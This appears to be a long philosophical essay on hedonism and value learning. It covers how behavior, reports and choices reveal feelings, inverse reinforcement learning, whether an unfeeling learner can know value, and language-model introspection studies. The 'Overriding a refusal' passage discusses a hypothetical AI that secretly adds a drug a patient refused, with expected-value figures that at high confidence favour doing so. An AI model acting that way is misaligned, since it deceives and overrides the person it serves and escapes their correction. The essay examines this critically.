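Sinhababu also gives an argument that doesn't appeal to fairness, though he applies it to survival rather than pleasure. As in the survey question about the man on the bridge, an agent can save five people only by pushing a bystander to his death. If you are one of the six and don't know which, your chance of dying is one in six if the agent pushes and five in six otherwise. So you should hope that the agent pushes, even if you care only about yourself. By the same reasoning, you should prefer the larger total of pleasure whenever the number of people is fixed, since your expected share is the total divided by that number.

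This argument gets from self-interest to adding up everyone's pleasure and pain without any claim about what pain feels like. But real people usually know who they are, and the bystander has no selfish reason to hope for the push. Sinhababu needs a reason to think that the hopes of people who don't know their own identity reveal what is good. The argument also no longer favors the larger total when the number of people varies. Someone who will be a random inhabitant of one of Parfit's two worlds would choose the one with ten billion people, where they can expect a hundred units of pleasure instead of one.

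## What behavior and reports reveal about how people feel

Nobody can introspect a stranger's toothache, so anyone who wants to take it into account has to infer it from evidence such as a swollen jaw, a call to the dentist or the stranger's complaints. A value learner, which estimates what people value from data about them, has only this kind of evidence. How much anyone can learn from this evidence depends on what painfulness is.

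Austen Clark thinks painfulness is a matter of motivation. In *Painfulness is not a quale*, he writes that a typical pain not only produces a sensation but also grabs people's attention, makes them want it to stop, and brings anguish that it may never end. In a passage that Hewitt quotes, Clark argues that two sensations could share all their felt qualities and still differ in how painful they are, because the people feeling them have different preferences. He concludes that painfulness is at most a disposition to avoid the sensation.

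If Clark is right, an observer who knew everything a person would do to escape a sensation, in any circumstances, would know how painful it was. If painfulness is a felt quality, as Hewitt thinks, this knowledge would only be evidence of how painful it was, though perhaps very good evidence.

### Feeling without the behavior, and behavior without the feeling

Hewitt answers Clark much as she answered Street, by saying that the aversion may itself be felt. If it is, two people with the same bodily sensation but different preferences have different experiences overall, because only one of them feels the aversion. This answers Clark's argument but doesn't show that aversions are felt, so Hewitt looks for cases in which people's behavior doesn't match their feelings.

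In one imaginary case, a woman smiles, sighs and asks for more whenever someone pricks her with a pin. She is in great pain and desperate for the pricking to stop, but she can't make her behavior show it. Hewitt thinks a milder version has really occurred. C. W. Sem-Jacobsen, who stimulated patients' brains through implanted electrodes, reported in 1968 that one patient smiled, laughed and seemed to enjoy it. One day she suddenly became angry and said she was fed up and did not enjoy the stimulation at all. The report is hard to interpret because she may have enjoyed the earlier sessions and then grown tired of them.

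Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) describe a clearer case. Doctors were stimulating the brain of a man with Parkinson's disease, and the current made him laugh. At first he found this amusing, and several of the doctors began laughing too. As the stimulation continued, he said the laughter had become unpleasant and asked them to stop.

The case is evidence against judging feelings by laughter or facial expressions. But the man also complained and asked the doctors to stop, and Clark can count this as part of the man's disposition to avoid the experience. So the case leaves open whether there is more to displeasure than everything a person is disposed to do about it.

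People with severed spinal cords provide the opposite kind of case. If something harmful touches such a person's leg, the leg may pull away in a way that can look like a sensible decision about how to escape, but the person reports no pain. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews fifty years of evidence that the spinal cord can learn without the brain. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, rodents with severed cords learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid shocks to the foot, and then learn it faster with the other leg. So even learning to avoid something doesn't prove that an animal feels it.

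Clark can reply that the disposition that matters belongs to the whole person and depends on the brain. Someone who feels pain thinks about how to escape it, even if they never move. Hewitt answers by imagining a paralyzed person whose mental disability is so severe that they don't understand cause and effect. This person can't plan an escape or even understand that they need one, yet it seems they could still be in pain. Newborn babies can't plan either, and most people think they feel pain.

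Hewitt admits that this is not conclusive. William James suggested that an emotion is the experience of one's own bodily state, so perhaps people who imagine pain are only imagining clenched teeth and tense muscles. Hewitt cites an experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline. The drug changed their mood only when the experimenters also put them in a slightly cheerful or irritating situation. This is a problem for the view that each bodily change produces a single mood, but James could reply that the cheerful and irritated volunteers' bodies differed in other ways.

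The agreement about newborns is also fairly recent. According to *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, surgeons in the 1980s routinely operated on infants with muscle-blocking drugs but without adequate pain relief. A baby given such a drug can't cry or struggle, so the drug removes the behavior that would have alarmed the surgeon.

Even without drugs, babies' faces are an uncertain guide to what they feel. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* (2017), Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues studied 56 newborns who needed a heel prick for a blood sample. They filmed the babies' faces, recorded their electrical brain activity and measured their cortisol, a stress hormone. Among babies with low cortisol, those with larger brain responses also grimaced more, with a correlation of 0.60. Among babies with high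 cortisol, the correlation was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Stressed babies had larger brain responses, but their faces did not show this.

Jones and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether a larger brain response means more pain, so we can't conclude that stressed babies were in more pain than they seemed to be. Sugar water raises the same difficulty. A review of 74 studies, which *Improving the treatment of infant pain* discusses, suggests that sugar relieves pain during short procedures. Yet in a randomized trial it changed neither the brain response to a heel prick nor the reflex that pulls the foot away. Perhaps the sugar only calmed the babies' faces. Or perhaps it made the prick less unpleasant, and the brain response reflects the sensation of the prick and not how bad it feels. Babies can't settle this by telling us how the prick felt, as adult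 patients could.

### Wanting something without enjoying it

People also often infer feelings from choices, assuming that people pursue what they enjoy. Kent Berridge and colleagues have spent decades testing that assumption, beginning with rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do human infants. Berridge calls the reaction to sweetness "liking", in quotation marks, because it may occur without conscious pleasure. He calls the drive to get a reward "wanting", which may also be unconscious.

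*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts early experiments from a time when most scientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. The researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains, and these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they did not lick their lips more. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

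Berridge and Kringelbach think this changes how to interpret the "pleasure electrode" cases. In the 1960s, a patient known as B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his brain more than a thousand times in a session and protested when his doctors took the button away. His doctor, Robert Heath, reported that B-19 felt pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach observe that Heath never quoted him saying so, and that the stimulation mainly made him want more stimulation and more sex. Two decades later, a woman with a brain electrode stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety and great thirst.

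The woman's case is good evidence that people can work very hard for something that is not especially pleasant. B-19's case is weaker evidence, because if a doctor doesn't quote a patient saying "that feels nice," that is hardly evidence that the patient didn't feel pleasure.

Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory that it is efficient for evolution to specify a single goal, such as a sweet taste, that both motivates an animal to seek the reward and produces an emotion when the animal gets it. By contrast, Corns (2014) argues in *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness* that unpleasantness and motivation can each occur without the other, and that even together they are not enough to make a pain painful.

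The experiments don't settle the dispute between Clark and Hewitt either, because lip-licking is behavior just as much as pressing a lever is. They also don't refute Heathwood, who thinks a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants it for its own sake, because a rat that runs toward food wants something it doesn't have yet. The experiments do count against the simpler assumption that people enjoy something more the harder they try to get it. Addiction is the obvious exception, but the assumption is probably a good rough guide in everyday life.

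### Choosing more pain

Addicts may know that they no longer enjoy the drug, but people can also choose the worse of two experiences because they sincerely misjudge which was worse. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put one hand in cold water and then the other. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which still hurt, but less. Half the students had the long trial first. Throughout both trials, all the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

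After 60 seconds the average discomfort rating was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds. The students had known from the start that there would be a third trial, and the researchers asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose ratings fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

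Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cold water in the short trial causes 8 units of pain per second for 60 seconds, or 480 units in total. The long trial starts the same way but continues for another 30 seconds at 6 units per second, which adds 180 units for a total of 660. A person who wanted to minimize pain would choose the short trial. But suppose people judge an episode by averaging its worst and last moments, as Kahneman and colleagues think they roughly do. The short trial then scores (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 and the long one scores (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, so the long one seems less bad despite containing more pain.

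The problem here doesn't depend on pains adding up, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake and argue that the students would have taken a dry towel after 60 seconds if someone had offered one. One might reply that a better memory is worth half a minute of mild pain, but the students gave no sign that they were making this trade, and one muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

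The same thing happens in hospitals. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterward judged the whole procedure. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on the later judgments, which depended on how bad the discomfort was at its worst and at the end. A doctor could therefore improve a patient's memory by adding a few minutes of milder pain at the end. *More pain or less?* (Broome 1996) asks whether doctors ought to do this. Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree to it in advance, while most who had experienced both versions would choose to repeat the longer one.

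A value learner that observes only which version of a procedure patients choose will infer that the longer one is less painful, but if it observes patients asking the doctor to stop as soon as possible, it will infer the opposite. Resolving the conflict requires knowing which of these choices is the mistake.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program uses a record of someone's actions to estimate a *reward function*, a list of how much that person values each action in each situation. Most of these programs assume that people choose perfectly, or well apart from random mistakes. Neither assumption fits the students, who erred in a predictable direction.

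A natural solution is to have the program work out a person's goals and their mistakes at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They write *R* for a person's reward function and *π* for their *policy*, which is everything they would do in every situation. A *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns the person's goals into behavior, including all their biases and errors. So the person's behavior satisfies

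*p*(*R*) = *π*

The program can observe *π* and has to find *p* and *R*. But any reward function fits the observed behavior if it is paired with a planner that produces that behavior whatever the person's goals are. Suppose the program observes someone pulling a hand out of cold water and drying it. All of the following explanations fit.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
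| Relief from the cold | Sensibly, with ordinary human mistakes |
| More of the cold | By always doing the opposite of what those same habits would recommend |
| To make exactly these movements, for their own sake | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By making these movements whatever they want |

More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the program is already given everything the person would ever do. When several theories fit all the data, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it down. By this measure, the explanation on which the person wants more of the cold is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only puts a minus sign in front of both the goals and the planner, and the two signs cancel.

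The last two explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. Given a description of the person's behavior, a few extra lines of code are enough to add "and they want exactly this" or "and they want nothing". The sensible explanation has to describe all of their many biases in detail. For instance, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay more or less for goods depending on those digits, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

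People nevertheless interpret one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and which choices are reasonable, and that they don't learn these assumptions from observation alone. A program with such assumptions might also learn from behavior, but someone has to supply them, and the wrong ones can make it very confident in the wrong goals.

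Armstrong and Mindermann present the result as an instance of Hume's principle that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what a person wants is a psychological fact, as descriptive as what they do, and the proof concerns the difficulty of inferring the first from the second. Hume's question arises later, because a program that has inferred what people want still has to determine whether what they want is good.

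### From preferences to feelings

Even if a program has the right assumptions and works out exactly what everyone prefers, those preferences don't by themselves show how people *feel*, which is what a hedonist needs to know. Phoebe, in Carlsmith's story, prefers her life as a physicist to a somewhat more pleasant life in an experience machine. A program built on the assumption that people always prefer whatever feels better would wrongly rate her own life as the more pleasant one. To avoid this error, it would need information about which of her preferences concern how her life feels.

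Even if people cared only about pleasure and pain, their choices wouldn't show whether one person's feelings were more intense than another's. Suppose a dentist's drilling causes Ana 8 units of pain per minute and an injection causes her 4, while for Ben the figures are 4 and 2. Both think a minute of drilling is as bad as two minutes of injection. If all of Ana's other pleasures and pains are also twice as intense as Ben's, they will make the same choices in every situation, including gambles. Yet if the dentist has only one dose of anesthetic, giving it to Ana would prevent twice as much pain as giving it to Ben.

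Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which behavior is best. They rightly regard this as harmless if the aim is to help one person get what they want. But it matters to a hedonist who adds up everyone's pleasure and pain, because the multiplier determines how much Ana's pain counts against Ben's, and the constant determines whether a person's life is pleasant or unpleasant on balance. If every moment of someone's life felt 5 units worse, they could still rank all their waking options in the same order. We could detect the difference from their choices only when one of the options was to feel nothing, as when a patient chooses between a general anesthetic and staying awake.

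So a program needs assumptions that link behavior to feeling. Hewitt offers some support for one. People seem to need conscious experience to reason about what they perceive. Patients with blindsight, who have lost the experience of seeing, can sometimes walk around furniture they can't describe. Hewitt argues that a person who sees a lion likewise needs a conscious signal that the lion is bad before they can think about how to escape. Hewitt also suspects that only some feelings could serve as this signal. People could still recognize bananas if their experiences of red and yellow were swapped, but they might no longer avoid lions if good and bad feelings were.

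Hewitt presents this as an intuition, not a worked-out theory. If it is right, behavior is good evidence of whether an experience feels good or bad, because creatures whose bad feelings attracted them to lions would not survive long. Behavior is much weaker evidence of how intense the feeling is, since Ana and Ben would run from the lion equally fast.

### Asking people how they feel

The obvious way to find out more about how people feel is to ask them. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls verbal reports the gold standard of evidence about emotion, and a definition that pain researchers used for decades gives reports almost as much weight. Under that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers were to accept an experience as pain if the person regards it as pain and reports it as people report the pain of an injury. This is a wise rule for doctors, because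 dismissing real pain does more harm than believing a mistaken patient, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate.

A person who rates last week's colonoscopy as a 6 has to notice how it felt, remember it, sum it up and turn it into a number. Only the first step uses introspection, so a report can be wrong even if Sinhababu is right that introspection is reliable. The students in Kahneman and colleagues' study made their mistake in summing up. Most of them knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they said it had caused less discomfort overall.

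Researchers can avoid the problems of memory by asking people how they feel at the time, as the colonoscopy study did every minute. In *experience sampling*, a phone prompts people at random moments in daily life to say how they feel. But asking may change what people report. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) cites evidence that attending to a pleasure can make it fade and that asking people to explain their feelings can lead them to invent explanations. A report may therefore be accurate about how someone feels when answering but not about how they felt before being asked.

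We also can't tell from momentary ratings whether two people use the numbers in the same way. Doctors often ask patients to rate pain from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Someone who has passed a kidney stone may call a broken finger a 4, and someone who has never been seriously hurt may call it an 8. Their fingers may hurt equally, or the second person's may hurt twice as much. Asking people therefore doesn't solve the problem of Ana and Ben, because the ratings, like their choices, show only how each person's pains compare with that person's other pains.

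Researchers can compare a report with the person's earlier reports, behavior, or brain activity. When these disagree, it is often unclear which to believe. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the users "wanted" the drug unconsciously and felt no pleasure from it. The dose had no detectable effect on their hearts or circulation, but they may still have felt a faint pleasure that they failed to notice. The most direct evidence that they felt nothing is their own report, and they were wrong about how often they pressed each button.

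A brain scan doesn't settle such cases, because researchers learn which brain activity accompanies pain by scanning people who say they are in pain. A computer program that estimates people's moods from their messages or heart rates doesn't settle them either, if its designers train it to predict the ratings people give themselves. Even if it predicted those ratings perfectly, it would repeat any mistake that everyone makes.

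Still, a conclusion is better supported when different kinds of evidence agree. When a man says his tooth hurts, holds his jaw, can't sleep and pays for an emergency appointment, the best explanation is that his tooth hurts. The evidence is weakest when only one kind is available. *Can they Feel?* concerns brain-injured patients who, much like the paralyzed person Hewitt imagined, are aware but can't speak or move in response to anyone. Their doctors have no choices or reports to go by, so they have to compare the patients' brain activity with that of people who were able to say how they felt.

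## What a value learner without feelings could know about value

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who can predict everything that human bodies do but has none of our feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes him asking whether such a Martian, lacking compassion and piety, could know what was going on at a commemoration of the armistice. A value learner without feelings would be in a similar but worse position, because it has only people's words and choices to learn from.

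A value learner without feelings might still know from trustworthy people that pain is bad. It might also rank experiences correctly from worse to better, or understand what is bad about the bad ones. It could do the first two without the third. For example, a wine merchant with no sense of smell can know from the critics that a vintage is excellent, and can rank a cellar by their scores, without any idea of what the critics enjoy.

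### Taking people's word for it

Sinhababu says that if 99.9 percent of botanists agree about something, the rest of us should defer to them, and that if they disagree widely, we should have no opinion. People agree that pain is bad much more than they agree about most moral questions, so a learner that followed this rule would believe that pain is bad. But Sinhababu also thinks people can agree for bad reasons, as he suspects they do about caring for elderly parents. The learner would need some reason to think the agreement about pain is different.

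Sinhababu argues that people learn the badness of pain by introspection, which has a good record on matters such as how bright an experience is. A learner without feelings could follow this argument. It could compare thousands of people's judgments of brightness with readings from a light meter, find that they rise and fall together, and infer that introspection is also reliable about pleasure and pain. So Sinhababu should allow that it could believe that pleasure is good about as reasonably as his readers can. But it couldn't check that belief by feeling pleasure itself, as Sinhababu does when he has doubts and eats something that tastes nice.

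Lee considers someone who knows pain only from the outside, as a certain brain state, and concludes that this person isn't in a position to know that anything bad is happening. Lee limits this conclusion to the route Lee describes, which goes from how pain feels to its badness. The person might still find out by asking.

On Rawlette's theory, which she first set out under the name Hewitt, the learner could know less. If our concepts of goodness and badness come from feeling them, a learner without feelings might know that the sentence "pain is bad" is true without understanding it, just as someone might trust that a friend's note is true without being able to read the language it's in.

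The comparison with the note seems too harsh. People blind from birth mean by "red" the color that sighted people mean, and they know a good deal about red things, such as that ripe tomatoes are red and that drivers should stop at a red light. A learner could similarly mean by "bad" what people mean by it, and know that bad things are worth preventing. Rawlette can reply that the learner has only borrowed the concept, and that nobody would have it if nobody had ever felt bad. That may be true, but people can know things using borrowed concepts.

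Some philosophers would deny the learner knowledge for a more general reason. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) is inclined to think that our beliefs rest ultimately on conscious experiences that present something as true. Patients with blindsight can reliably guess where an object is, but they don't seem justified in believing that it is there. On this view, a learner without consciousness isn't justified in believing that pain is bad or even that it rained yesterday, so the objection isn't specific to value. A being could also be conscious without ever feeling good or bad. Mogensen describes one, called Artemis, who reflects on what is worth doing and acts on the answer. Mogensen counts testimony among the things that could plausibly justify such judgments.

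### Ranking experiences

People who know what an experience is like usually know roughly how good or bad it is, as in Lee's examples of drinking coffee, swimming in a pool and petting a friendly wombat. A learner without feelings has to rely on other evidence. Rawlette recommends ratings, behavior and brain activity over introspection even for comparing one's own pleasures, and a machine might combine these better than a person does. Her theory is therefore compatible with a learner that doesn't grasp badness but ranks experiences more accurately than we do. Sinhababu and Lee can accept this too, since the learner would be using other people's introspection.

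The learner would still lack something that feeling provides. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. Maya steps barefoot on a sharp nail. According to Mørch, she could immediately predict, without observing anyone first, that everyone who has this feeling will try to avoid it unless they have some further reason not to. The learner can make the same prediction only by generalizing from many cases. With enough cases it might predict just as well, but it would have trouble with an experience unlike any in its data, such as the effect of a new drug. It would have to ask the first volunteer how the drug felt.

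Feeling also protects people from bad testimony. Lee's hedonic invert has to ignore the evidence of the burn to believe that the pain is good. If the data given to a learner without feelings were full of lies about burns, the learner would reach the same conclusion without ignoring any evidence it had. A child who heard the same lies would find out on first touching a hot stove that burns are at least not pleasant.

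### Feeling pain for the first time

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new knowledge about value. His argument follows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. In Mørch's retelling, Mary knows all the physiology of pain but has a condition that prevents her from feeling it. She discovers a cure, takes it, and burns her hand. On Kahane's view, as Mørch explains it, she learns what pain is like, why it is bad, and why we should not inflict it.

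Kahane argues against internalism about practical reason, roughly Bernard Williams's view that people's reasons depend on what they already care about. After the burn, Mary would probably say that she now understands something about all the burned patients she has read about, who were suffering long before she was burned. This is a difficulty for an internalist, who could say that the burn gives Mary a strong new desire, and therefore a new reason, but that she has learned something only about herself. Kahane thinks other theories that make value depend on people's attitudes face a similar difficulty.

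One reply is that Mary already had everything she needed to act. Before her accident she could keep children away from stoves and give the morphine to the patient who needed it more. Similarly, an engineer can build a good bridge using a theorem whose proof she doesn't follow. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Kahane, because the engineer still doesn't know why the theorem is true.

Understanding a proof helps an engineer in unusual cases, where it's unclear whether the theorem applies, but it's less clear that feeling pain helps in the same way. For example, it might be hard to judge whether years of mild backache are worse than an hour of agony, and Hewitt concedes that people who have felt both can't reliably work out such totals by introspection. So never having felt pain may be a fairly small practical disadvantage if honest and competent witnesses are available.

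Philosophers also dispute whether Mary learns any new fact. David Lewis thought that people in her position gain only abilities, such as being able to imagine and recognize the experience. Brian Loar and David Papineau think they learn to represent a fact they already knew in a new way. If any of them is right, a learner without feelings lacks a skill or a way of thinking, but it isn't missing any facts about pain. Mørch objects that Mary's new knowledge also explains why people try to avoid pain, and it is unclear how an ability or a new way of representing an old fact could explain that.

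People who can't feel injuries are a poor guide to what a value learner without feelings would lack. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* says that they feel no pain at all, rather than a pain that doesn't bother them. But a pain researcher who has talked at length with a few of them reports on the International Association for the Study of Pain's website that they describe some feelings as "yuck" or "weird in a bad way". They presumably also know what grief and loneliness are like. According to Rawlette's theory, such a person already has the concept of badness, and feeling a burn for the first time would teach them only that burns are bad too, and how bad. A learner that had never felt anything would lack much more than Mary did.

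### Ignorance and indifference

The Mary case concerns what people know, but someone might know that another person is suffering and not care. Sharon Street has called explaining such a person's mistake the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics. In *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, Atiq (2025) proposes that they lack acquaintance with the suffering. Bertrand Russell counted acquaintance as a kind of knowledge, and Atiq argues that anyone acquainted with another person's suffering would necessarily be motivated to relieve it.

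Nobody can be acquainted with another person's suffering, because two people's pains are distinct even if they feel exactly alike. Atiq thinks empathy is the closest we can get, since distress at someone's pain is itself unpleasant. We can relieve this distress by helping or by looking away. Atiq compares looking away to wishful thinking and counts helping as a kind of intellectual courage.

This account is attractive partly because its premises don't come from ethics. Mark Johnston, for example, imagines someone with perfectly reliable blindsight, who has true beliefs about where everything in a room is without seeing any of it. This person seems to lack something worth having, apart from any moral question. A value learner might similarly have true beliefs about who is suffering, and how much, without being acquainted with any of the suffering.

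A learner without feelings need not be indifferent to suffering. Even if acquaintance with suffering guarantees a motive to relieve it, other things can produce the same motive, including the goals that designers give a system. Atiq's claim that acquaintance guarantees this motive in human beings is also open to doubt. Atiq defines suffering as including a felt aversion to the pain, so anyone acquainted with it would want it to end. But someone who could feel a stranger's toothache through a wire might cut the wire, which would end their own pain and not the stranger's. Atiq can say that this person would lose knowledge, but few people would put up with a toothache to keep that knowledge.

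Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, draws a stronger conclusion about machines. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. Véliz considers algorithms a functional kind of moral zombie, and argues that they can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they aren't sentient. One must have felt pain, Véliz says, to understand what it means to inflict it. In Véliz's view, an algorithm's values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Beings that don't feel can't, on this view, value anything, so they can't act for moral reasons.

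Kahane's argument gives some support to the claim about understanding, but the claim about moral reasons is more doubtful. Mogensen discusses a character invented by Warren Quinn, a man with an urge to turn on any radio that is off, though he gets no enjoyment from it and sees no good in it. The urge may explain what he does, but it doesn't make his behavior sensible. Quinn thinks the man lacks a belief that turning on radios is good in some way, while Declan Smithies thinks he lacks a feeling. Mogensen argues that either the belief or the feeling would be enough to make his behavior sensible.

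If Mogensen is right, Véliz's algorithm is like the radio man only if it has nothing that amounts to a belief that the items on its list are good. Before her cure, Mary could surely have bandaged a child's burn because she believed burns are bad for children. Véliz could answer that Mary had other feelings, and could reasonably ask whether a system with none could care about the child. But acting for a moral reason may require only a belief like Mary's.

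### Which evidence a hedonist learner should trust

If Sinhababu is right that introspecting pleasure and displeasure is the only reliable source of beliefs about what is good, a learner should give reports of present feeling more weight than moral opinions, which mostly come from unreliable processes. It should also give them more weight than choices, since people sometimes choose the more painful of two experiences, as students did in an experiment where they held their hands in cold water.

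Developers don't build language models this way. The models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and then from people's judgments about which of several answers is better. The writing includes descriptions of toothache along with sermons, advertisements and novels, and the basic task of predicting the next word doesn't sort these by how reliable their authors were about value.

A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a learner has no idea whether a certain experience is good, and that it receives yes-or-no answers from sources whose errors are independent. If a source is right with probability *r*, its answer multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by

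*r* / (1 − *r*)

A report that is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 9. An opinion that is right 55 percent of the time multiplies them by about 1.22, so eleven such opinions that agree count for about as much as one report. Opinions that are right half the time leave the odds unchanged, no matter how many agree.

People publish far more opinions about how to live than reports of how they feel at the moment. If those opinions are even slightly better than chance, and their errors are independent, together they will outweigh the reports. But people copy their moral opinions from one another, so eleven people who heard the same sermon may provide little more evidence than one. A learner would need to know where people got their opinions, and people rarely say this in their writing.

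The hedonist also has a more awkward problem, because reports of present feeling show only which experiences are pleasant. The learner can't use introspection to check the premise that pleasant experiences are good and nothing else is. If it gets the premise from what people say about value, it will also learn that friendship and freedom are good, because people say that too. If its designers supply the premise, they are imposing a theory that most people reject.

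So the case for trusting reports of present feeling above all other evidence is only as strong as the case for hedonism. Someone who isn't a hedonist can still accept part of the advice, by treating these reports as the best evidence of how people feel, and opinions and choices as evidence of what else matters to them.

### If the feeling is not the value

If Carlsmith is right that acquaintance with pleasure reveals only how it feels, a learner without feelings lacks a descriptive fact about pleasure, but it is in no worse a position than Wendell in his hot bath to know whether pleasure is good. Wendell's conviction that Allan wronged Phoebe would then be as good evidence as his belief about the bath, and a learner that discarded it would lose evidence.

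The learner may be missing even less if pain is bad because people want it to stop, as Heathwood's theory suggests, since wanting something need not feel like anything. The learner would still have to infer what people want from imperfect evidence, but feeling pain wouldn't teach it anything more about value. However, if Kahane is right that suffering is bad because of what it is like to dislike a sensation, a learner that knew only that people disliked their pains would again lack the most important knowledge, of what that dislike is like.

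### Overriding a refusal

These disagreements matter in practice when what a person says they want conflicts with what a learner predicts they would enjoy. A system that manages a patient's medicines might infer from her sleep and messages that she would feel better on an antidepressant she has refused, and add the drug to her pills. If the system accepts hedonism, its reasons are much like Allan's.

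Mogensen gives a similar example, in which a woman's housemate secretly adds meat to her vegan stew in quantities too small to taste. Mogensen thinks this is wrong whether she avoids meat for her health or on principle, and even if the housemate is worried about her well-being. On Mogensen's view, we owe it to people to respect their choices, and not just as a way of promoting their welfare.

A hedonist can't accept that as a basic principle but has other reasons to take refusals seriously. First, the patient may know something the system doesn't. Suppose the system thinks the drug has a 90 percent chance of giving her 10 units more pleasure and a 10 percent chance of causing her 100 units of misery. The expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the system should leave her pills alone. Second, people who expect a system to override them will stop telling it how they feel, which would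 be a serious loss for a learner that depends on honest reports.

Both reasons weaken when the system becomes more confident or more secretive. If it is 95 percent sure, the expected result is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, and it should add the drug. If she never finds out, she won't stop talking to it. The system can also be very sure and still be wrong, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, what a learner concludes about people's goals depends on assumptions that no one can test by observing their behavior.

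Sinhababu's conclusion, taken strictly, provides better protection because it leaves other moral claims in doubt. A learner that saw an even chance that overriding a refusal was wrong in itself would have a reason not to do it, however pleasant the result. But it couldn't learn from introspection how much weight to give this reason compared with pleasure. Designers who worry about how it would weigh the two could prohibit it from overriding refusals, though few would do so on hedonist grounds.

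### Whether language models have feelings to consult

A learner that had feelings and could introspect on them would not have to depend on testimony in the way described so far. Some recent experiments test whether language models can report on their own internal states.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in Claude models and asked whether they noticed. For the concept of text in capital letters, Lindsey subtracted a model's internal activity on a passage in ordinary letters from its activity on the same passage in capitals, then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. In one case the model answered that it detected an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The best models identified the planted concept in about a fifth of the trials, and they almost never reported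 one when Lindsey had planted nothing. Since nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept, the correct answers must have depended on the model's internal state.

A study from the same year had less favorable results. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, so it seemed to have no special access to itself. The two studies are compatible because they tested different models on different internal states.

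Neither study tested for feelings. A system can detect its own states without feeling anything, as a laptop does when it displays a low-battery warning. Lindsey could check the models' answers because he knew which concept he had inserted, but nobody knows how to produce a felt pleasure in a model or confirm that one is present.

What models say about their feelings doesn't settle whether they have any. They learn from text in which people describe pleasure and pain, so they can produce convincing descriptions whether or not they feel anything. Their denials aren't much better as evidence, because developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt, found that prompts directing models to attend to their own processing often led them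 to claim experiences. In one model, suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made such claims more common, and strengthening those features made them rarer. The model's denials might be insincere, or the manipulation might have made it more likely to repeat what human writers say about themselves.

Even a conscious model might not feel pleasure or pain. Mogensen points out that many theories tie emotions to the state of the body, and a language model has no body. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano expects early attempts at artificial consciousness to lack convincing emotion.

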